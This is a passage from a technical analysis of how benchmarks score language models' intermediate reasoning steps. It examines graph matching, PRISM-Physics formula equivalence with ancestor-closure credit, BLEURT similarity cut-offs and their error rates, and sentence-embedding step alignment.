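Graph accuracy adds another safeguard by requiring aligned steps to cite the same nodes. A step about the wrong month would often cite the wrong fragment too. But a model that cites the right fragments and misdescribes them passes both tests. Graph similarity gives weaker protection because the edit-distance search finds its own pairing. It can pair Oliver's Tuesday step with his Thursday step without adding any edit distance for the nodes, although the edges may then match poorly.

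The check on the final answer removes many of the remaining false matches. If a model calculates Oliver's Thursday training as half of Monday's, it writes 4 / 2 = 2, which has the same values as the reference's 2 * 2 = 4. Its total is then 16 instead of 18, so both graph scores are zero. σ therefore affects the score only when the answer is right. Most steps that lead to a right answer are probably sound, so the rule has more chances to reject good steps than to accept bad ones.

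GPT-4's results fit that expectation when Chen and colleagues tested it on 50 questions from each task. On GSM8K it answered 94 per cent correctly, but only 10 per cent of its graphs matched the reference, so 42 of its 47 right answers had graphs that were marked wrong. On AQUA-RAT the figures were 78 and 4 per cent, so 37 of its 39 right answers had graphs that were marked wrong. Chen and colleagues' own system, a much smaller model trained on the reference graphs, answered only 21.4 per cent of the GSM8K questions correctly, but 13.4 per cent of its graphs matched. About 63 per cent of its right answers therefore had matching graphs, compared with 11 per cent of GPT-4's.

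GPT-4 is unlikely to have reasoned badly in nine out of ten of the problems it solved. As on SCONE, the published scores don't separate the possible causes. With about 4.5 steps per GSM8K reference, only 11 per cent of graphs would remain intact if 39 per cent of steps failed independently.

### From numbers to formulas

A formula with named quantities keeps much of the information that a set of numbers loses, including which quantities are related and how. Let a be Natalia's sales in April and m her sales in May. A comparison of formulas should treat m = a/2, m = 0.5a and a = 2m as equivalent, but reject m = 2a. It should also reject j = a/2, where j is her sales in June.

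*PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma et al., 2025) applies this idea to physics problems from a book of qualifying exam questions for American doctoral programmes. Each node in its reference graphs is a formula, with edges to the formulas derived from it. To build a graph, a language model copies out the formulas in the published solution that mark significant progress. For each formula, it lists the earlier ones it classifies as necessary to derive it. Every formula must lead to a final answer. A script and then a language model check the graph, and a graph that fails goes back for another attempt.

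The language model also rewrites the question to define every variable a solution needs, because the checker can't detect when two solutions use different names, such as x and a, for the same variable. The model under test is then prompted to use those variables, with "less text and more formulas".

Comparing two formulas takes two stages, neither of which uses a language model. The script first substitutes known constants and converts units. This makes Coulomb's law with the constant k comparable to the version with 1/(4πε₀), and 50 Hz comparable to 50 per second. It then tests whether the two equations have the same solutions:

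1. Pick one variable at random and give every other variable a random value between 2 and 20.
2. Solve both equations for the chosen variable.
3. Compare the solutions, allowing a relative difference of one in a million.
4. Repeat up to 40 times. Accept the formulas as equivalent if at least ten trials yield solutions and no trial finds a difference.

One trial can miss a difference between two formulas. Zhao and colleagues give the example of x = A₀ + A₁t²δ and x = A₀ + 2A₁t²δ, where δ is about 10⁻⁸. Solving for x or A₀ gives almost the same result for both equations, but solving for A₁ or t reveals the factor of 2. If half of the choices of variable reveal it, the chance of missing it in all ten of ten trials is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

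The random values are all positive because most physical quantities in such problems are. Kepler's third law can be written as T = 2π√(a³/GM) or T = 2πa√(a/GM), and the two forms can disagree when a is negative. Since a is the size of an orbit, this disagreement has no physical meaning, and sampling positive values avoids it.

Negative solutions can still prevent equivalent formulas from matching. The speed of a falling object satisfies v² = 2gh, which people would normally treat as the same statement as v = √(2gh). But the first equation also has a negative solution for v, so the solution sets differ unless the solver discards negative roots. The published description of the algorithm doesn't mention this step.

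The method also needs at least one variable to solve for, so it wouldn't work on GSM8K as written. "48 / 2 = 24", "24 * 2 = 48" and "1 + 1 = 2" are all just true. Someone would first have to name the quantities, and a wrong name would change the claim. Even some of the physics formulas have this problem. A sample graph in *PRISM-Physics* includes the integral of sin θ from 0 to π, which equals 2 and has no free variable, and the algorithm has no rule for that case.

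### Ancestor-closure scoring

STREET requires every step to match for full graph accuracy. Zhao and colleagues instead give credit for a matched formula and for all its ancestors in the reference graph, meaning every formula from which a path leads to it. If F is the set of reference formulas, M the set that the model's solution matches and Anc(M) the set of their ancestors, the score is:

S = |M ∪ Anc(M)| / |F|

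Suppose a problem asks for the momentum p of an object of mass m after it falls from height h. A reference solution might contain these formulas:

- F1: U = mgh, the initial potential energy
- F2: K = ½mv², the final kinetic energy
- F3: ½mv² = mgh, from F1 and F2
- F4: v = √(2gh), from F3
- F5: p = mv, the definition of momentum
- F6: p = m√(2gh), from F4 and F5

The next table compares ancestor closure with strict matching, which counts only the matched formulas, and with prefix credit, which counts everything up to the last matched formula in the reference's order.

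| What the model writes correctly | Strict matching | Prefix credit | Ancestor closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½mv² = mgh and p = mv | 2/6 | 5/6 | 4/6 |
| v = √(2gh) only | 1/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| p = m√(2gh) only | 1/6 | 6/6 | 6/6 |

In the first row, prefix credit rewards the model for F4 although it never calculated the speed. Ancestor closure does not credit F4 because no path leads from it to either matched formula. It still credits F1 and F2, which the model must have used to write the energy equation.

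The second row is less clear. A model can derive v = √(2gh) from the equations for constant acceleration without using energy, and it would still get credit under closure for the formulas for potential and kinetic energy. This is useful if the aim is to avoid penalising a different method, but the score no longer shows which steps the model took.

PRISM gives full marks to a correct final answer without any reasoning, as the last row shows, whereas STREET would give the same output a graph accuracy of zero. PRISM's step score therefore can't be lower than its final-answer accuracy if the same checker marks both, because every formula in a graph leads to a final answer. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 54.1 per cent on steps and 29.4 per cent on final answers. Zhao and colleagues conclude from such gaps that final-answer accuracy severely underestimates reasoning ability. Part of the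 gap comes from partial credit for unfinished or wrong solutions, which seems reasonable, but the scoring rule ensures that the step score is higher whenever the two differ.

### What the optimality proof assumes

Zhao and colleagues call their graphs and scoring rule optimal and prove two theorems to support this. Both theorems are about when one formula justifies another, meaning that matching the first is enough to award credit for the second. They assume that a single formula always suffices to justify another, which excludes cases where two formulas justify a third only together. They also assume that justifications follow the order of the reference solution.

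Under these assumptions, the first theorem establishes a one-to-one correspondence between systems of justification and graphs whose edges run forward. The second concerns "admissible" scoring policies, which must credit every matched formula, credit the ancestors of everything they credit, and credit nothing beyond the matched formulas and their ancestors. Ancestor closure is the only such policy. This follows almost directly from the definition, since the first two conditions demand at least the closure and the third allows no more. (The paper's formal definition also has the relation running the wrong way: read literally, the earlier formula justifies the later one, whereas the scoring rule needs the reverse.)

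The theorems don't prove that a model that writes a formula has also derived the formula's ancestors in the graph. Whoever draws an edge assumes that it has, and this assumption fails in the kinematic solution above.

In the paper's sample graph, one correct formula can earn credit for all 24. The problem gives an electric field and asks for (a) the charge density and (b) the total charge, Q. The answer to (b) is Q = 0, and the other 23 formulas are all its ancestors. A model that writes only "Q = 0" therefore gets full marks, including for the charge density in part (a). The sample's instructions for formatting the answer even include the sentence "Your final answer should be Q=0".

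Some of that credit goes to wrong formulas. The tenth formula correctly gives the divergence of the stated field, which falls off as e^(−br)/r. The twelfth is supposed to follow from it, but gives the divergence of a field with r² in the denominator instead. The units stated for the field's constant also fit r², so an exponent was probably dropped. A model that correctly solves part (a) as written won't match the reference charge density. If it then finds Q = 0, which is right for either field, closure still credits it with the reference's wrong density.

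### Agreement with human graders

To test the scorer, Zhao and colleagues took ten problems from each of seven areas of physics and had experts grade DeepSeek-V3's solutions. Two experts graded each solution, and a third stepped in when their grades differed substantially. Zhao and colleagues compared the scorer's results with the experts' grades using Kendall's τ_b, which measures how closely two rankings agree and corrects for ties. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no association and −1 for opposite rankings.

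| Scorer | How it works | τ_b | Permutation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Formula matching with ancestor closure | 0.346 | 0.0001 |
| Language model as judge | One verdict per solution, 0 or 1 | 0.294 | 0.006 |
| PSAS-S | A language model scores each step separately | 0.213 | 0.021 |

PRISM came first, but 0.346 is modest agreement. Without ties, it would mean that PRISM and the experts ordered about two thirds of all pairs of solutions the same way. Zhao and colleagues don't report how well the experts agreed with each other, which would show how much higher a scorer could be expected to get.

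The lead over the language model is also uncertain. The paper reports p-values for each scorer against chance, but none for the difference between scorers. Those p-values suggest that each coefficient has a standard error of roughly 0.1, about twice the gap between the top two. The language model was a weak competitor because it could only give 0 or 1, which produces many ties and can't reflect partial credit. The experiment tested the equivalence check and ancestor closure only together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

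### Which calculations become nodes

Each formula in a PRISM graph carries equal weight, so the choice of formulas determines how the marks are distributed. In the sample graph, evaluating the integral of sin θ counts as much as finding the charge density. The instructions call for formulas that reflect significant progress, but a language model judges which ones do.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, give much more detailed rules. They compare mathematical reasoning in 12 languages and so need nodes that don't depend on any language. A language model, GPT-5.4, extracts the nodes from English solutions under instructions that include the following:

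- Prefer one combined equation, such as 2 + 1 = 3, to separate nodes for its parts.
- If the solution both sets up a calculation and evaluates it, keep the evaluated version unless something else depends on the set-up.
- Keep a fact from the question only if a later calculation needs it and doesn't already make it plain.
- Leave out bare constants, boxed answers and branches that the solution later abandons.
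- Keep the solution's own arithmetic instead of inventing new symbols for it.

These rules would merge some of the small steps that PRISM counts separately. People who checked a sample of the graphs judged 97.5 per cent of the nodes and 96.5 per cent of the edges valid. That is good evidence that the nodes reflect the solutions, though a different selection of nodes might have passed the same check.

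The criterion for a match also avoids several of the errors in the table of cases. A step matches a reference node if it contains the same quantity in the same role with the same value, whatever the variable's name. If the node is r = 16 - 3 - 4 = 9, a model that derives r = 9 gets full credit, whereas STREET's rule would reject that step because 16, 3 and 4 are missing. Stopping at r = 16 - 3 counts as an attempt, and getting r = 11 counts as an error. The drawback is that a language model has to decide what role a quantity plays.

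### Reasons given in words

Zhao and colleagues exclude problems that need a purely verbal answer, such as whether an equilibrium is stable. They also report that equivalent formulas can still fail to match, either because they are equivalent only in the context of the problem, for instance after a change of variable in an integral, or because the parser misreads the notation, particularly for vectors and integrals.

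Explanations in words can also disappear from problems that the checker does cover. In one *PRISM-Physics* example, a rope pulls a leaking bucket of water up a well. When an object loses mass, its equation of motion may need an extra term for the momentum that the lost mass carries away. The original solution explains that this term is absent because the water has no velocity relative to the bucket as it leaves. The rewritten solution keeps the equation but drops the explanation. A model whose reasoning never addressed the extra term would write the same equation and get the same credit.

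Zhao and colleagues found that wrong conditions and assumptions were among the most common first errors in models' solutions. A formula checker detects such an error only if the error changes a formula. They plan to add a small language model alongside the checker for verbal answers.

Zhang and colleagues' nodes can also contain set relations, inequalities and fixed expressions such as "bad_coloring(k) -> contradiction", so a graph can record that a case is impossible even if no equation in the solution expresses this. But the rules still exclude verbal statements that can't be put in such a form, so an explanation like the one about the leaking water would get a node only if someone first turned it into a relation between velocities.

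## Scoring similarity of meaning with BLEURT and a cut-off

Explanations in school science and logic puzzles contain few calculations and follow no fixed sentence pattern, so comparing exact text or numbers wouldn't work. If a reference step reads "the cheese will remain cold in the refrigerator", a model may well write "cheese stays cold in a fridge", and σ should count the two as a match. For EntailmentBank, Dalvi and colleagues chose BLEURT, a metric that researchers at Google had trained to predict how highly people would rate a translation. BLEURT scores each pair of sentences, and two conclusions count as the same if their score is above 0.28. Ribeiro and colleagues adopted the method for ARC and AR-LSAT because the steps in both are free text, but used a cut-off of 0.25.

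### How BLEURT turns two sentences into a number

Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short word sequences that two texts share. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, object that such counts can't properly reward a sentence that makes the same point in other words. Their metric starts from BERT, a language model that turns each token of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the words around it. BERT processes the reference x and the candidate y together, with a special token in front of them. The vector v for that token represents the whole pair, and a linear layer turns it into the score:

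f(x, y) = W·v + b

Training sets the weights W, the constant b and the weights inside BERT. After BERT's ordinary training, this happens in two stages.

For the first stage, Sellam and colleagues altered 1.8 million Wikipedia passages to make about 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs. They blanked out words and had BERT fill the gaps, which gives a fluent sentence that may mean something else. They also translated sentences into another language and back, which usually gives a paraphrase, and dropped random words from about 30 per cent of the results. Nobody rated these pairs, so BLEURT learned to predict the outputs of existing tools, including BLEU, ROUGE and a classifier that labels one sentence as entailing another, contradicting it or doing neither.

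In the second stage, BLEURT learned from human ratings of translations, mostly of news, collected for the annual WMT competition. Training minimised the average squared difference between BLEURT's score and the human rating. The number of rated pairs available for training ranged from 5,360 for the 2017 competition to 147,691 for 2019.

BLEURT's scores agreed with human ratings much better than BLEU's. On the 2017 data, the average correlation was 0.82 for BLEURT and 0.48 for BLEU. On the 2019 data, where the ratings were noisier, Kendall's τ was 0.34 for BLEURT and 0.23 for BLEU.

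A translation rating doesn't quite measure whether two statements are equivalent, though. One wrong date may still leave a translation good overall, but it usually makes a reasoning step wrong. BLEURT also takes only the two sentences as input, so it can't check whether a conclusion follows from the premises that the model cited for it.

### The calibration behind 0.28

Dalvi and colleagues used a checkpoint (a saved version of the trained model) called BLEURT-Large-512 and checked it against 300 pairs of sentences that they had scored by hand. They report:

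- a correlation of 0.67 between BLEURT's scores and the human ones
- a sensitivity of 0.88, meaning that BLEURT accepted 88 per cent of the pairs that people considered a match
- a specificity of 0.80, meaning that it rejected 80 per cent of the pairs that people considered different.

They chose the cut-off using "a subset of 300 manually labeled pairs" and tested it on the remaining pairs, where it reached an F1 of 89 per cent. The quoted phrase could mean 300 pairs from a larger set or some of a set of 300. They also don't state which cut-off the sensitivity and specificity belong to, though it is probably 0.28.

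The figures are at least consistent with each other. If m is the share of true matches among the labelled pairs, precision is 0.88m / (0.88m + 0.20(1 − m)). When m is about two thirds, precision is 0.90 and F1 is 0.89, as reported. But F1 depends heavily on m. If only 30 per cent of the pairs had been true matches, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given an F1 of 0.75. The F1 of 0.89 therefore describes BLEURT's performance on that mixture of pairs, and a weak model would produce a mixture with far fewer matches.

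The sensitivity and specificity estimates are also somewhat uncertain because they come from 300 pairs. If 200 of the pairs were matches and 100 weren't, sampling error alone would give a range of about 0.83 to 0.92 for sensitivity and about 0.71 to 0.87 for specificity.

This is still more checking than most similarity functions in this field have had, and it gives usable error rates. About 12 per cent of correct steps fail to match, and about 20 per cent of wrong steps match.

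### What the error rates do to a score

Suppose a share p of a model's steps really do match the reference in meaning. The share that passes is then

0.88p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.68p

A model that gets every step wrong would still pass 20 per cent of the time, and a perfect model would pass only 88 per cent of the time. A real difference of ten percentage points between two models would therefore appear as about seven.

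Inverting the formula gives an estimate of p from a published score. The 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 71.2 on intermediate conclusions in the easiest version of EntailmentBank's task and 35.9 in the hardest. If its trees contained as many conclusions as the reference trees, these F1 scores are also pass rates, and the estimates of p are 75 and 23 per cent.

The second estimate is probably too low. In the hardest version, many generated conclusions rest on the wrong leaves, and the alignment pairs some of them with a blank text, which they can't match. If there were no false matches, a pass rate of 35.9 per cent would mean that 41 per cent of the conclusions were right. The true share is probably between 23 and 41 per cent, which is a wide range for a score that the paper reports to one decimal place.

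Ranking models is safer than estimating p only if the error rates are the same for every model, and they may not be. BLEURT should reject fewer correct steps from a model that learned its phrasing from the reference graphs. Suppose 75 per cent of such a model's steps are correct and BLEURT accepts 92 per cent of those. A prompted model gets 80 per cent of its steps right but phrases them less conventionally, so BLEURT accepts only 80 per cent of the correct ones. If the false-match rate is 20 per cent for both, BLEURT accepts 74 per cent of all the trained model's steps and 68 per cent of the prompted model's, which ranks the trained model higher even though fewer of its steps are correct.

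The errors have a larger effect on scores that require a whole graph to match. If each correct step independently has an 88 per cent chance of passing, a chain of n correct steps passes with probability 0.88ⁿ, which is 68 per cent for three steps, 53 per cent for five and 36 per cent for eight.

The assumption that steps pass or fail independently is doubtful, because steps in one graph share a topic, a vocabulary and an author. If a model's phrasing differs from the reference in one step, it probably differs in the next one too, so failures should cluster in certain graphs. Clustering raises the share of graphs in which every step passes. The table shows how large this effect could be if the average pass rate per step remains 88 per cent. In the third column, half the graphs have a pass rate of 98 per cent per step and the other half 78 per cent.

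| Correct steps in the chain | Independent errors | Two kinds of graph | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 71% | 64% | 88% |
| 5 | 53% | 60% | 40% | 88% |
| 8 | 36% | 49% | 4% | 88% |

The lowest figures would require that no graph ever had more than one failed step, which is hard to imagine. The highest would require all the steps in a graph to pass or fail together. The true figures seem most likely to be a little above those for independent failures, so σ would still reject a large share of good long chains.

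EntailmentBank reduces the problem slightly, because its models don't have to write the final conclusion. A tree with three steps therefore has only two generated sentences to compare, and both would pass 77 per cent of the time if their results were independent. In STREET's version of the same questions, the model has to write the final conclusion as well.

False matches matter less for whole graphs, because every other step has to pass too. A five-step chain with exactly one wrong step would pass about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a chain with no wrong steps. But this calculation assumes that every wrong step has the same 20 per cent chance of passing, and some wrong steps are much closer to the reference than others.

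### Negations, numbers and names

One of EntailmentBank's inferences combines "when a light wave hits a reflective object, the light wave will be reflected" with "a mirror is a kind of reflective object". The conclusion is "when a light wave hits a mirror, the light wave will be reflected". A model that repeats the first premise has made no inference, but its output differs from the correct conclusion by only one noun phrase.

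Dalvi and colleagues examined 100 steps from trees that had failed somewhere. In 41 per cent of the invalid steps, the conclusion just repeated an input sentence. In another tree, the model concluded that a person outside a dark room can see the person inside. The correct answer was that they can't, so the conclusion was wrong only because it lacked a "not".

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested how metrics respond to small changes like these. They collected 1,000 sentences in ten languages, each with a human translation into English as the reference and a decent machine translation. They then introduced errors into the machine translations one at a time, using 35 kinds of edit, and had people check the results, which gave about 31,000 examples. One edit turns "recommended" into "didn't recommend", and another changes 1979 to 1997.

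BLEURT-20, a later BLEURT checkpoint, scored the intact translation higher than the damaged one for 98.8 per cent of critical errors, a category that includes negations, wrong numbers and wrong names. BLEU did so for 80.3 per cent.

But a similarity function with a cut-off doesn't rank two candidates. It takes one step at a time, and the damage has to push the score below a fixed line. So the size of the drop matters, and Karpinska and colleagues measured that too. With r for the reference, t for the translation, t′ for the damaged version and S for the metric, they calculated

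z = (S(r, t) − S(r, t′)) / (S(r, t) − S(r, empty text))

A z of 1 means that the error costs as much as deleting the whole sentence. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, reproduce the results for BLEURT-20 and add their own metric, NegBLEURT, which they trained to respond to negation. Some of the averages are:

| Edit | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
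|---|---|---|
| Replace the sentence with an unrelated one | 0.81 | 1.64 |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Replace a name with another name | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Repeat the last word four times | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Negate the sentence | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Replace a word with its opposite | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Put the whole sentence in lower case | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Misspell a word | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Replace a word with one that is too general | 0.05 | 0.13 |
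| Change a number | 0.05 | 0.09 |

A wrong number lowers the BLEURT-20 score about as much as a spelling mistake does, and less than removing the capital letters does. Negating the sentence lowers the score slightly less than repeating its last word. The repeated premise about light waves is close to the edit that makes a word too general, since "reflective object" is a broader term for "mirror". That edit lowers the score only a twentieth as much as deleting the sentence would.

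Suppose a good paraphrase scores 0.80 and an empty text scores 0. A changed number would then lower the score to 0.76, a negation to 0.68 and a wrong name to 0.64. An edit would need a z above 0.65 to bring the score under the 0.28 cut-off, and none of these small edits would come close. σ would reject a step with one of these errors only if its correct version had barely passed. BLEURT-20 gives a similar score, 0.67, to a real example from Anschütz and colleagues in which a sentence both paraphrases and negates its reference.

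These results don't apply directly to EntailmentBank. Karpinska and colleagues chose references of 15 to 25 words, whereas a reasoning step can be as short as "eruptions block sunlight". Changing one word in three probably lowers the score by more than changing one in twenty. The tests also used a different BLEURT checkpoint.

BLEURT-Large-512 rejected most of the wrong pairs in EntailmentBank's sample, with a specificity of 0.80. Nobody has reported how many of those pairs were near misses. If most of them paired unrelated sentences, the specificity on pairs that differ by a missing "not" could be far below 0.80.

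The results of one study look better for BLEURT. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added artificial errors, including negation, to human translations and summaries and checked whether the scores of various metrics fell. Their list of failures includes many well-known metrics but not BLEURT, which they tested only on translation.

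However, a metric passes these tests if errors lower its score at all. In one test, He and colleagues appended copies of the last four words to each translation. BLEURT's average score fell from 0.716 to 0.666 with ten copies, but rose to 0.689 with thirty. BLEURT still passed because 0.689 is lower than 0.716, but no sensible cut-off would separate those two averages.

In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) argue that the test design used by Karpinska and colleagues makes recent metrics look more robust than they are. Chen and Eger use a harder test that pairs a correct paraphrase with a wrong near-copy. A good metric should prefer the paraphrase. For the reference "Bilateral trade has increased to more than $100 billion a year", the paraphrase spells out "one hundred billion dollars" and the near-copy has $814 billion. For "Emerging economies will remain weak", the paraphrase replaces "economies"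 with "markets" and the near-copy replaces "will" with "won't".

This is much closer to what σ has to do, which is to accept the paraphrase and reject the near-copy. If the near-copy scores higher, any cut-off low enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the near-copy. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, which compares BERT's vectors for individual words, did no better than chance on these tests.

Chen and Eger think metrics shouldn't measure similarity at all, because a false statement can be very similar to a true one. They propose using models trained to judge whether each sentence entails the other. Their metrics were much more robust to the artificial errors than standard metrics were, but agreed less well with human ratings of translations. Combining the two kinds of metric improved both results. BLEURT was already trained on the output of an entailment classifier in its first stage, but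 this was one of several training signals, and training on ratings in the second stage could weaken its effect.

Anschütz and colleagues retrained BLEURT directly on examples of negation. They assembled 68,780 sentence pairs, half of them paraphrases labelled 1 and half negated sentences labelled 0, and added 9,264 rated translations so that the metric would still respond to other errors. They then trained a very small BLEURT checkpoint on most of this data for 500 steps.

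NegBLEURT responds strongly to negation, but hardly more than BLEURT-20 to a changed number (0.09 against 0.05). It also barely reacts to shuffled words, perhaps partly because it was trained from a small checkpoint. This is a serious weakness for scoring reasoning steps, because "mosquitoes eat animal blood" and "animals eat mosquito blood" contain nearly the same words. NegBLEURT mostly fixes the error it was trained on, so a benchmark designer would need training pairs for every kind of small mistake that matters in the subject.

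### Why 0.28 can't simply move to another benchmark

A cut-off is set on one checkpoint's scale, and different checkpoints need not share a scale. BLEURT's linear layer can output any number. Anschütz and colleagues describe BLEURT scores as lying between 0 and 1, but Karpinska and colleagues note that BLEURT has no specified range, so they used an empty text as a fixed point.

Developers mostly judge a metric by how well its scores correlate with human ratings. Adding 0.1 to every score leaves that correlation unchanged, so two checkpoints can correlate equally well with human ratings even if a cut-off of 0.28 accepts many more pairs with one than with the other.

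A BLEURT cut-off chosen for one checkpoint may not work for another. A cut-off of 0.28 rejected most non-matches in EntailmentBank's sample with BLEURT-Large-512, but with BLEURT-20 it would accept the negated paraphrase, whose published score is well above 0.28.

A simple conversion between scales wouldn't always help either. Multiplying all of a metric's scores by the same factor or adding a constant to them leaves z unchanged, because both the factor and the constant cancel out. BLEURT-20 and NegBLEURT have very different values of z, so no conversion of this kind can make their scores agree. NegBLEURT is an extreme case because its developers deliberately changed its behaviour, but any further training can change which errors lower a score the most.

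The kind of text also matters. Sellam and colleagues tested BLEURT on short descriptions that programs had generated from database entries, a task very different from news translation. Without training on such descriptions, BLEURT did about as well as BERTScore, and it improved after training on some human ratings of them. The study measured only how well the scores correlated with human ratings. A cut-off can fail even when that correlation is high, because a change of subject can raise or lower all the scores without changing their order.

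Ribeiro and colleagues cite EntailmentBank for the method but don't explain why they use 0.25, name a checkpoint, or report any calibration. If they used EntailmentBank's checkpoint, their lower cut-off accepts at least as many pairs, so sensitivity can't fall and specificity can't rise. If they used a different checkpoint, the two cut-offs aren't comparable, and 0.25 could be the stricter one.

For ARC, the choice of cut-off probably matters less than the difficulty of the task. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *METGEN* that T5-large got 34.4 per cent of trees entirely right in the easiest version of EntailmentBank's task, scored with a cut-off of 0.28. In STREET, a model of the same size got 17.1 per cent of the ARC graphs right with a cut-off of 0.25. A slightly lower cut-off on the same BLEURT checkpoint can't have caused the drop. STREET's version is harder because the model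 also has to choose the answer and write the final conclusion.

For AR-LSAT, the lack of calibration is more worrying. In the sample puzzle about lockers, one reference step reads "Kids who can share lockers: Juan, Nita, Trisha" and the next "Kids not sharing lockers: Rachel". If a model puts Rachel in the first list instead of Trisha, the step is wrong, but nine tenths of its text is right. Replacing "can share" with "cannot share" reverses the claim. Logic puzzles consist largely of names, positions and negations. In the translation tests with BLEURT-20, a wrong name or a negation lowered the score on average by only 15 to 20 per cent as much as deleting the whole sentence did.

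T5 and GPT-3 both scored zero on AR-LSAT's graph accuracy. The low cut-off doesn't explain this, since false matches would have raised the scores. False non-matches don't explain it well either. AR-LSAT graphs average about 5.8 steps, and at BLEURT's error rates on EntailmentBank, nearly half of correct graphs would still have passed. Either BLEURT does much worse on this kind of text, or the models hardly ever produced a correct graph. The second seems more likely, since Ribeiro and colleagues found that most of the correct answers on this task were due to chance.

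Calibrating σ properly for a new benchmark would take little work compared with annotating the graphs. Someone would have to label a few hundred pairs, including plenty of near misses, then choose the cut-off on one half and report the error rates on the other.

### A matching conclusion from the wrong premises

EntailmentBank scores the premises of a step separately from the text of its conclusion, and the two scores can disagree completely. Suppose the task supplies three sentences:

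1. When a light wave hits a reflective object, the light wave will be reflected.
2. A mirror is a kind of reflective object.
3. A torch produces light waves.

The reference combines sentences 1 and 2 to conclude that light waves are reflected when they hit a mirror, then adds sentence 3 to reach the hypothesis, that a mirror reflects the light of a torch. A model writes the same intermediate conclusion, word for word, but cites sentences 1 and 3 for it and adds sentence 2 at the end.

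The model's conclusion doesn't follow from the sentences it cites, since neither mentions a mirror. The alignment still pairs it with the reference's only intermediate conclusion because the two share a leaf. Their texts are identical and their BLEURT score passes the cut-off, so the F1 for intermediate conclusions is 1.0. The F1 for leaves is also 1.0, because the tree uses all three. The F1 for steps is 0.0, because both steps cite the wrong inputs.

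Models do make this kind of mistake. Hong and colleagues manually compared 100 steps from METGEN, a system that builds a tree one inference at a time, with 100 from Dalvi and colleagues' older method. The conclusion relied on an input fact that the step didn't cite in 17 per cent of the older method's steps and 2 per cent of METGEN's. The comparison doesn't show how many of these conclusions also matched the reference text, but a model that has learned what the next conclusion usually looks like could easily write it without the right support.

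The score for intermediate conclusions alone does not show the problem. STREET's graph accuracy does, and so does EntailmentBank's overall score, because it also requires the steps to be correct.

When a step's structure is correct, both scores depend entirely on BLEURT. If the model correctly cites sentences 1 and 2 but only repeats sentence 1 as its conclusion, the step adds nothing, yet it gets full marks unless its BLEURT score falls below the cut-off.

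Hong and colleagues also used BLEURT scores to guide the search for a tree, instead of a component trained to do this. With only the right leaves in the input, the share of entirely correct trees fell from 37.0 to 28.8 per cent. With irrelevant sentences added, it fell from 28.0 to 3.2 per cent, and the search hardly ever picked the right leaves. The trained component had obvious advantages in this comparison, but similarity of meaning was clearly a poor guide to which premises an argument needs.

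Small choices in the scoring code can matter as much as the cut-off. Hong and colleagues found that the official script counted all of a tree's intermediate conclusions as correct if their precision was 1, instead of requiring an F1 of 1. A tree could therefore leave out a conclusion and still get full marks on this measure. Under the original script, the 11-billion-parameter T5 got every intermediate conclusion right in 52.9 per cent of trees in the easiest version of the task and 53.2 per cent in the version with irrelevant sentences. Dalvi and colleagues give 38.5 and 31.5 per cent in an updated version of their paper. If the correction accounts for the whole change, it moved these scores by more than any difference between the systems Hong and colleagues compared on the same two versions of the task.

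BLEURT is still used for texts with many acceptable wordings, though not necessarily with a cut-off. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) uses it alongside BLEU to measure the quality of generated text, because BLEURT handles paraphrase better than BLEU does. However, the paper uses a large language model to judge whether a generated conclusion contradicts its premises.

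## Matching steps by sentence embeddings

BLEURT takes two sentences as input together, so it has to run once for every pair. This takes little compute if each generated step's premises leave it only one possible partner. But some benchmarks don't record premises, so every generated step has to be compared with every reference step. A sentence encoder needs fewer runs for this. It is a language model that turns one sentence at a time into a vector, and its developers train it to give sentences with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. Each pair can then be compared by simple arithmetic on the two vectors. With 8 generated steps and 12 reference steps, BLEURT would have to run 96 times and an encoder only 20 times.

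### From vectors to an F1 score

The usual measure of how close two vectors u and v are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A script calculates it for every pair, discards the pairs below a cut-off, and assigns the remaining steps one to one so that no step counts twice. If a model writes n steps, the reference has g steps and the script finds m matches, then

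- step precision = m / n
- step recall = m / g
- F1 = 2m / (n + g)

A greedy assignment takes the most similar pair, sets both steps aside and repeats. The Hungarian algorithm looks for the assignment with the highest total similarity. Suppose the cut-off is 0.35 and the similarities are:

| | Reference step 1 | Reference step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated step A | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Generated step B | 0.75 | 0.20 |

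The greedy method pairs A with 1. That leaves B and 2, whose similarity of 0.20 is below the cut-off, so F1 is 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with 2 and B with 1 because their total similarity is higher (0.70 + 0.75 rather than 0.80 + 0.20), and F1 is 1. The greedy method always finds at least half of the largest possible number of matches, since each pair it takes can block at most two pairs from a largest set of matches.

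The Hungarian algorithm can also miss matches if the script applies the cut-off only after the algorithm has paired the steps. For example, there might be two ways to pair two generated steps with two reference steps, one with similarities of 0.90 and 0.20 and the other with 0.50 for both pairs. The algorithm chooses the first because its total is higher, but if the cut-off is between 0.20 and 0.50, this gives one usable match instead of two. *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which matches a model's calls to external tools rather than its reasoning steps, gives every pair below the cut-off the same fixed penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the algorithm chooses the two usable matches.

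An early form of the method had neither a cut-off nor a one-to-one rule. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, gave each generated step the score

(1 + highest cosine with any reference step) / 2

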